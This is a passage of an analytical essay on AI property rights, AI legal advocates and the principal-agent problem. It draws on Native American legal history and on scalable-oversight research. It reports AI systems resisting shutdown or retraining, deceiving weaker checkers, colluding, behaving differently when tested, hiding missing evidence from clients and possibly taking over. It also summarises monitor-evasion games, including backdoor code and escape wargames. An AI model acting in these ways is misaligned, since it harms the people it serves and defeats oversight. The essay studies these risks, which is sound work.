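In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems would respect human property if humans gave them property too. He asks why the other 49 states do not seize Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. They hold back mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterward, and people who fear losing what they have stop working and investing. Russia's economy collapsed after the Bolsheviks confiscated industry and crops between 1918 and 1921. AI systems that owned property under the same law as humans would have a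 similar reason to leave human property alone, because each would worry about being next. On this view, humans could keep their property without being strong or useful, as long as the same rules covered them and AI systems.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, relies on trade. They start from present law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and a capable system with those goals has reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs below, with the humans' first, are invented to show the structure.

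| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **Humans attack** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the other side holds back, attacking brings 80 instead of 50. If it attacks, fighting back brings 20 instead of nothing. So both sides attack and get 20 each.

A promise not to attack would not help, because after a breach nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over injuries, so that they and humans could make billions of small, enforceable deals. A company might give a system computing power in return for a cancer drug. Suppose that such trade eventually adds 100 to each side's payoff from peace. If the other side holds back, holding back then brings 150 and attacking brings 80. But a side that expects an attack still does better to fight, so peace lasts only while each trusts the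 other to keep it.

The argument also depends on humans having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would because of comparative advantage, the idea that even someone who is better at everything gains by specializing. Suppose an AI system can do $1,000 worth of drug design or $30 worth of gardening in an hour, and a person can do $20 worth of gardening. The system does better to design drugs and pay the person to garden. This works while AI labor is scarce. If another copy of the system costs only $5 an hour to run, that copy can do the gardening, and an hour of the person's work is worth little more than $3.

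Something like this happened on Puget Sound, where settlers stopped needing the tribes' fish once outsiders' boats could supply the canneries, and the state then restricted the tribes' fishing. Assadi's argument avoids this problem because in his account people could live off what they own without selling labor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* they argue that AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore ours, just as nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. The systems might not need to rely on reputation if they could inspect one another's minds or jointly build a successor that they all trusted. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a law giving most property to a much weaker group could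 last. They imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge, and expect humans would soon be running it.

Assadi anticipated part of this. He doubts that AI systems could read one another so easily, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and he notes that people, unlike animals, can negotiate. Amazon, for example, does not rob an ice cream seller on a beach, even though it is far more sophisticated than he is. But Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single system becomes dominant, if AI systems coordinate far better than people do, or if they settle on property rights for AIs alone. He thinks these outcomes are unlikely because he expects AI systems to join human firms and markets gradually, over many years. Some of his evidence for gradual change, such as the models' trouble with booking flights, is already out of date.

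Assadi also addresses the obvious historical objection, the taking of Indian land. He concedes that it went further than most conquests but doubts that it served American interests. In his account, Jackson abandoned a workable policy toward the Cherokee out of racism and because the government could not keep settlers off their land. Removing the Cherokee made other tribes distrust American offers and prolonged costly wars.

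Those costs were real, but they are not the ones Assadi's argument predicts. Taking Cherokee land did not make white landowners in Georgia fear for their own farms. *Johnson v. M'Intosh* had already based American land titles on a rule that treated Indian ownership as inferior, and investors trusted those titles. Everyone could see whose property was at risk, and the line between humans and AI systems would be at least as easy to see. The Maine land claims are better evidence for Assadi, because the tribes' claim there cast doubt on other people's titles. But the claim could do so only after a federal court had agreed that the Nonintercourse Act protected the tribes.

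Ordinary ownership did not reliably protect Indian land either. From 1887 Congress divided many reservations into private plots, and many of the Indians who received them eventually held the same kind of title as their white neighbors. By 1934 Indian land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to about 48 million. The government had sold what it called surplus land, and many owners had sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar outcome without any confiscation, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until most humans cannot afford even basic goods.

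## Humans represented by AI advocates

People could respond to Kolt's warning about laws that no person can follow by having AI systems follow the law for them, just as tribes without lawyers of their own hired outsiders. An AI advocate, a system that argues a person's case, might be able to draw on every statute and cost a few dollars. But tribes also learned that much can go wrong when a client cannot judge what its lawyer is doing.

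### Lawyers who worked for a share

Ralph Case, who filed the Sioux claim to the Black Hills in 1923, sympathized with the Sioux and represented them for 35 years, but he was not a good lawyer. According to LaLonde's (1992) review of Edward Lazarus's book *Black Hills/White Justice*, Case gave the Court of Claims a 500-page statement of facts, then almost three years later an 18-page legal brief that did not address *Lone Wolf*, one of the government's strongest precedents. He also accepted $57 million in deductions for federal spending on the tribe, more than three times what the courts later decided the Hills had been worth. To get the case reopened, the lawyers who replaced him argued that the Sioux had in effect had no lawyer.

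Those lawyers, Marvin Sonosky and Arthur Lazarus, won the $106 million award. The Sioux refused the money, but their attorneys received a tenth of it, $10.6 million. The writer Peter Matthiessen concluded that the wealthy lawyer had won and his poor clients had lost. Arthur's son, Edward Lazarus, defends the lawyers in his book, though LaLonde thinks his wish to praise his father spoiled parts of it.

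A lawyer who gets a tenth of any money awarded has little to gain from the return of land. But the Claims Commission could award only money, so even a lawyer with no stake in the fee could not have won the Hills there. Percentage fees also gave tribes without money a way to hire a lawyer. In *Pueblo of Santo Domingo v. United States* (2002), a Court of Federal Claims judge awarded 10 percent to the lawyers for a pueblo whose land claim had been pending for 50 years. Few lawyers would work on a case that long without the prospect of a large fee.

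The Western Shoshone of Nevada had a stronger complaint. In 1962 the Commission found that settlers had gradually deprived them of their land. According to the D.C. Bar, some members objected that the tribe still owned much of it and that accepting compensation would amount to selling it. To set a price, the Commission needed a date on which the United States had taken the land. The Court of Claims later admitted that the parties might have picked a date "when the defendant had done nothing," according to ICT. The tribe's lawyers needed a date to win an award, and the government needed one to close the claim, so neither side had much reason to ask whether the United States had taken the land.

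Derocher's *Manifesting a Better Destiny* (2022) quotes Congress's aim of disposing of Indian claims "with finality." The Western Shoshone's claim was treated as settled even though the tribe refused to agree to a plan for distributing the money. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the government had paid them when it moved the money into a trust account. The government controlled that account as the tribe's trustee, so it had in effect accepted its own payment on their behalf.

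### A trustee with two clients

The government's position as trustee did even more damage at Pyramid Lake, also in Nevada. In 1913 the United States sued everyone who used the Truckee River in the state to settle who had rights to its water. It represented both the Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe, whose reservation includes the lake where the river ends, and the future farmers of the Newlands Project, a federal irrigation scheme that diverted the river upstream. The government claimed 10,000 cubic feet of water per second for the project and 500 for the reservation.

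The final decree, in 1944, gave the tribe water to irrigate crops but none to maintain the lake or its fish. Between 1920 and 1940 the lake had shrunk by about 20,000 acres. Its trout and another native fish, the cui-ui, could no longer reach their spawning grounds and nearly died out. In 1973 the government went back to court to claim water for the fishery, and the tribe joined the suit.

The Supreme Court ended that effort in *Nevada v. United States* (1983), holding unanimously that the 1944 decree bound the tribe because the United States had represented it. A private trustee cannot legally serve two clients with competing interests without their consent. But Justice Rehnquist wrote that the government "cannot follow the fastidious standards of a private fiduciary," because Congress had told it to serve both. The farmers kept the water, and the tribe's remedy was to seek damages from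 the government, which had already settled such a claim with the tribe for $8 million.

The conflict of interest may not have been the only cause. The justices saw no evidence that irrigation officials had pressured the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which seems to have dropped the fishery claim on its own. In 1926 its commissioner wrote that the Paiute should look forward to "a different means of livelihood." If that was the reason, the Bureau failed the tribe by sincerely pursuing an idea of its welfare that was not the tribe's own. An AI advocate with no hidden motive could fail the people it represents in the same way.

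Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different, and has trouble telling whether the agent is doing it well. Tribes reduced the problem by training their own lawyers and controlling the organizations that employed them, such as the Native American Rights Fund, which has an all-Native board. In Judge Boldt's courtroom, tribes with their own lawyers could ask for more fish than their trustee thought they should have.

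### AI legal help in 2026

Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) quotes the law professor Daniel Ho as saying that researchers know little about how well AI systems do legal work or what mistakes they make. More than 1,700 court cases have involved facts, precedents or laws that an AI system made up. That number is not an error rate, because it leaves out the filings that AI helped to write correctly.

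Ho and his colleagues blame the lack of good tests on institutions more than on technology. Testing legal work is expensive, the best data are confidential, and the companies and law firms that could run the tests have their own interests. They suggest having a neutral public body run them, such as the federal standards institute that already tests facial recognition. Where there is less money, they would start with areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, in which people are most likely to ask an ordinary chatbot for advice.

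Many of those people have no lawyer. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that American debt collectors filed about 4 million lawsuits in 2013, up from 1.7 million in 1993. More than 70 percent of the people they sue lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. Even New York's check-box form for defendants includes laches, the doctrine that cost the Cayuga $248 million, and a chatbot could explain the term in seconds.

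It may not be legal for a chatbot to do much more than that. Most states restrict legal advice to licensed lawyers, and it is unclear how these rules apply to AI tools. When a nonprofit called Upsolve began training volunteers to help New Yorkers with the form, it sued to protect itself and won an order from a federal judge, which an appeals court threw out. The rules are meant to protect clients from incompetent help, but like the old federal veto over tribes' lawyers, they could leave people with no help at all.

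Some states are loosening their rules. Arizona now lets companies not owned by lawyers provide legal services, and the number of authorized providers grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah tried something similar, and its regulator received only 20 complaints. Utah's supreme court tightened the requirements anyway, and the number of providers fell from 39 to 11.

Curl and colleagues doubt that AI will make it cheaper to win a lawsuit, even under better rules. The outcome depends on which side has the better lawyers, so if AI makes both sides more productive, each may do more work. Computers made it easier to search documents, but litigants responded by demanding more documents and handing over large numbers of irrelevant ones. A trade association of defense lawyers estimated that the two sides exchanged more than 1,000 pages for every page used at trial.

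This argument is weaker for people who now have no help. A debtor who answers a baseless lawsuit with a chatbot's help is much better off than one who never answers, even if the collector also uses AI. But for a small tribe or tenant group facing a large company, the extra work could be a serious burden, because the company can pay for more of it.

Human judges would also have to read what AI advocates wrote. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor, roughly estimates that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. By his calculation, moving the entire national budget for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by 30 percent at most. Courts could respond by making it harder to sue, which would hurt poor people most, or by taking longer. They could also delegate, as some state courts already do by handling debt cases in courtrooms without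 a judge.

Caputo expects AI to help judges too, by letting them query huge agency records at low cost. Curl and colleagues would accept AI arbitrators if both sides freely chose them, but they do not want AI to replace human judges. They acknowledge that this is a view about how the legal system should work, not a prediction. If governments did hand judging to AI, the backlog might disappear, and the client would be the only human who still needed to understand the case.

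### Agent advocates

A few companies already mediate much of what consumers do online. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect these companies, or rivals who want to replace them, to control most AI agents, which they call "platform agents." Such an agent might book its user a hotel that pays the platform a commission, and it would know the user well enough to argue very persuasively for that choice.

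Their alternative is an "agent advocate," which acts only for its user. They separate three questions about any go-between: whether it represents one side or shuttles between two, whose interests it serves, and how far it controls what the two sides can do. A lawyer should represent one side and serve that side's interests. The United States was supposed to be the Paiute's lawyer in 1913, but it acted more like a broker dividing a river.

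Kapoor and colleagues propose several measures to make agent advocates possible:

- **Models and computing power that platforms do not own.** An advocate might run on the user's own computer or a private server, using a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are public. A company could then not quietly change whom it served.
- **Credentials.** Each agent would carry a record of its abilities and of the person or company responsible for it. The record could also certify that the agent has a duty of loyalty to its user.
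- **Clearinghouses.** Independent services would watch transactions between agents for fraud and collusion, and give victims a way to complain.
- **Competition law.** Regulators would stop platforms from blocking outside agents.

The proposal would remove one obvious source of disloyalty, a company that profits from betraying the user, but it would not make the agent loyal. Kapoor and colleagues write that ensuring an agent's loyalty is a problem "far from solved." They also acknowledge that a company that started out on the user's side could change its mind, and that many earlier attempts to take power away from computing platforms failed. Publishing a model's weights does not help users much either, since hardly anyone can tell from them how the model will behave.

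Their paper is mainly about shopping, search and social media. If an AI-run government issued the credentials, it would decide which advocates people could use in disputes with it, as the Interior Department once did with tribes' lawyers.

### Can a weaker party check a stronger one?

If a person's AI advocate is much better at law than any human, one way to check it is to have another AI argue against it. In a 2018 paper, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two systems take opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides who won. They hoped that it would be harder to lie than to expose a lie, so that a judge who could not have answered the question could still pick the right side, a theory similar to the one courts work on.

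The early experiments were encouraging. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing a single expert argue for one answer, which might be wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) ran similar debates between AI models, which could quote the story and have the quotations checked automatically. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker AI judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without help.

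The debaters in these experiments had a text that the judge lacked, which made it easy for debate to help. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried other kinds of questions, such as mathematics and logic, debate still worked better than listening to one AI, but not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. A client who has not read the case file is closer to the judge who lacked the text, while a client who has read the file but cannot follow the reasoning is closer to the judge of the mathematics and logic questions.

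In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the odds of catching a deceiver change as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models of different strengths play games in which one tried to deceive and the other tried to catch it, then rated each model separately in each role, using a system like the one in chess. If the deceiver is rated *d* points above the checker, the checker's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so a checker rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

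They also studied whether a chain of checkers could close a large gap. A person might trust a modest AI to check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still, up to the advocate. Every link has to hold. For example, suppose that the advocate is 800 points abler than the first checker, and that the task is easier for the checker, who would be 400 points ahead of an equally able deceiver. If ability helps both sides equally, the formula gives these results:

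| Checks in the chain | Gap in ability at each check | Chance that one check works | Chance that all of them work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

A longer chain of checks helps up to a point, after which there are too many places for it to break. If the task did not favor the checker, a single check would work only 1 percent of the time, and a longer chain would do even worse. It therefore matters a great deal whether the advocate must make its work easy to check, for instance by attaching the exact passage behind every claim.

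Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of success in four games, assuming the best chain for each. The first checker ranked 400 points below the final deceiver on a public ranking of general ability, which means that people would prefer the deceiver's answers about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the checker had to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
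| Mafia | Find the secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks best, but it is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. On most of the question sets, though, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. So improving the judge may help more than limiting the debaters.

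The hidden flaw is probably the closest comparison to a client's situation. In the Maine settlement, a checker would have had to notice one short clause and work out how it would affect future laws.

These estimates are rough. Engels and colleagues extended trend lines fitted to models that are now well out of date, and they told the models to deceive instead of studying models that had learned to deceive. All the checkers were also AI systems, so the results do not show how far behind a human checker would be. But they suggest that a checker's success depends heavily on the task and that nobody should assume it.

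Debate also has two weaknesses that matter especially to clients. One is that a dishonest debater can build a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that an honest opponent cannot find. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate to prevent this and proved that it works under certain conditions. Roughly, tiny changes in how likely each step is must not change the conclusion. Many legal arguments probably fail that condition, since a case can depend on the meaning of one ambiguous word.

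The other weakness is that debaters might cooperate, although Engels and colleagues assumed they would not. As far as the record shows, the lawyers on both sides of the Western Shoshone case had no secret agreement, but each gained from accepting that the land was gone. An opponent has good reason to expose a false statement in an advocate's brief, but no reason to tell the advocate's client that a settlement is too low.

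### Whether agents report honestly

A client therefore depends on what its advocate reports, including bad news. Suppose an advocate cannot find a deed needed for the case. If the advocate tells the client, the client can search for the deed, perhaps in an attic, where by one account the Passamaquoddy found their treaty. If the advocate instead writes a confident brief without it, the client will not know that anything is missing.

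The invented precedents that Ho described are a related failure, because a system that makes up a case has not told its user that it lacks a real one. A careful lawyer can catch an invented precedent by looking it up, but an omission is harder to catch because there is nothing to look up.

### What might keep an advocate loyal

Competition between suppliers is the cheapest protection, but it works only if clients can tell a good advocate from a bad one. Curl and colleagues note that legal work is hard to judge even after the case is over, so clients rely on signs such as a lawyer's law school. The Sioux kept Case as their lawyer for 35 years. A second set of lawyers, who had a reason to look for his mistakes, exposed them. A client with an AI advocate could likewise pay another supplier to review its work, though this would be less useful if both suppliers used the same underlying model.

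Independent audits could compare thousands of cases, which no client can do. An auditor might give an advocate a file with a known weakness and check whether the advocate tells the client. The main difficulty is that AI agents often recognize tests, as Kolt noted, so good behavior in an audit may not carry over to real cases.

Clients could enforce a legal duty of loyalty, but exceptions can easily defeat it. In the Pyramid Lake case, the government had a strong duty to the Paiute, yet the Court excused it from the rule against serving two clients. A duty for AI advocates would have to ban divided loyalty outright and make a company or person pay damages when an advocate broke it. It could also require courts to read unclear terms in the advocate's contract in the client's favor, as the canons of construction require for tribes' treaties. But money may come too late to repair the harm, and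 the duty would need a court willing to enforce it. If the court were also an AI system built on the same model as the advocate, the client would have reason to doubt its judgment too.

Human lawyers who still understand the law would make the other protections work better. They could tell clients which supplier to trust, design realistic audits and argue that an advocate had broken its duty. They would need to know enough to question the AI's choices, but they would not need to be as good as the AI. A tribal council, for example, did not need to write its own briefs to notice that its lawyers were seeking money when it wanted land.

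That knowledge may be hard to keep. Lawyers learn by doing routine work as juniors, and Curl and colleagues warn that AI is likely to take over those tasks first. Law firms have little reason to pay beginners for work a machine can do much faster. Firms also had little reason to train Native lawyers in 1967, and the summer program in New Mexico existed because a federal anti-poverty agency paid for it.
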